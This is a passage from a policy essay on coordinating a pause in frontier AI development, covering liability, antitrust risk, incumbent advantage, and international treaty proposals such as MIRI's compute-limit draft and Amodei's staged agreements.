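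Liability for harm raises the expected cost of racing without requiring a new regulator. Amodei wants any new law to leave existing liability in place, so that a company could not defend itself merely by showing that it had followed the rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees but doubts that liability is enough on its own. The damages from a disaster large enough to justify a pause might well exceed what any company could pay, so the threat of lawsuits would deter companies least from taking the largest risks.

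Labs may also give up less for each unit of safety in a modest slowdown than in a complete halt. In the September essay, Amodei argued that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would give up little strategic advantage and might greatly improve safety. In the running example, he is claiming that c is low, since c is what a lab gives up as a fraction of the benefit. But c can still be high when a lab gives up little, if the measure achieves very little, and the six-week delay may be an example.

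### Cartels and antitrust law

Like a cartel, a pause is an agreement among competitors to hold back, and the labs could profit from it in the same way. If they could charge more for existing models because nobody was releasing better ones, the extra profit would lower c and make the pause more stable, at their customers' expense. So critics who suspect a cartel have a point even if the labs mean well, because a pause could last by working as one.

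The agreement could make this less likely by covering training but not prices or sales, setting public conditions for resuming, and having an auditor who reports to both the public and the labs. Alaga and Schuett see antitrust law as a major obstacle to their scheme and suggest that a third party could pass on the notices so that competitors would not have to deal with one another directly.

Of these instruments, a conditional pledge probably carries the greatest legal risk because it is an explicit agreement between rivals, but it also does the most to remove the fear of pausing alone. Limits that each lab adopts individually carry less legal risk but give less assurance. In September, Amodei said that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for this reason. Altman's view that OpenAI need not wait for an exemption is easiest to defend for measures a lab can take by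 itself, such as admitting evaluators.

### The advantage to incumbents

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that build custom models can't. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios already expected critics to accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its dominance (*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026).

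Sacks is right about fixed costs, since a $5 million audit is trivial for a frontier lab but could put a start-up out of business. Exempting companies whose models fall below some level of capability would solve most of this problem. It would also exempt smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Safety advocates consider these a danger in their own right, but such models are less important to a pause at the frontier.

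The form of the pause also affects who benefits. If every lab halts at once, the leader keeps its lead, whereas under a common ceiling on capability the leader has to stop first and the others can continue until they reach the ceiling too. In the moratorium model, laggards were the most reluctant to join a halt, so a ceiling might win them over. The leader would have to accept losing its lead, so a leader that proposed a ceiling would be harder to accuse of protecting its position.

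### Developers who stay out

Lifland thinks reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China. A pause that long could not hold among American labs alone, whichever of the instruments above they used. Amodei is more optimistic about what a domestic slowdown can achieve.

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, drafted a treaty for a longer pause, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used for training and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. Because the two sides would not trust each other, inspectors would track AI chips and check how they are used. The GovAI scheme begins only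 after a test reveals a danger in a model the developer already has, whereas a limit on computing power applies before training starts. Large clusters of chips are also much easier to detect than an algorithm. MIRI acknowledges in the draft that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI methods could make it less effective.

Amodei would begin with smaller agreements. According to ABC News, he considers a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses such as making biological weapons the most feasible, followed by joint standards for testing models before release, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. He compares the speed limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side its deterrent. However, a speed limit would need closer inspection than a missile cap. A few hidden missiles would not defeat a cap, but a hidden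 AI project could use its own models to pull further ahead.

Lifland would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American labs would resume as slowly as they could without losing the race. This resembles a conditional pledge between states, except that the United States would pause before China had agreed to do the same. Waiting would use up part of the American lead, so the United States would need a deadline and a way to tell by then whether Chinese developers had slowed down.
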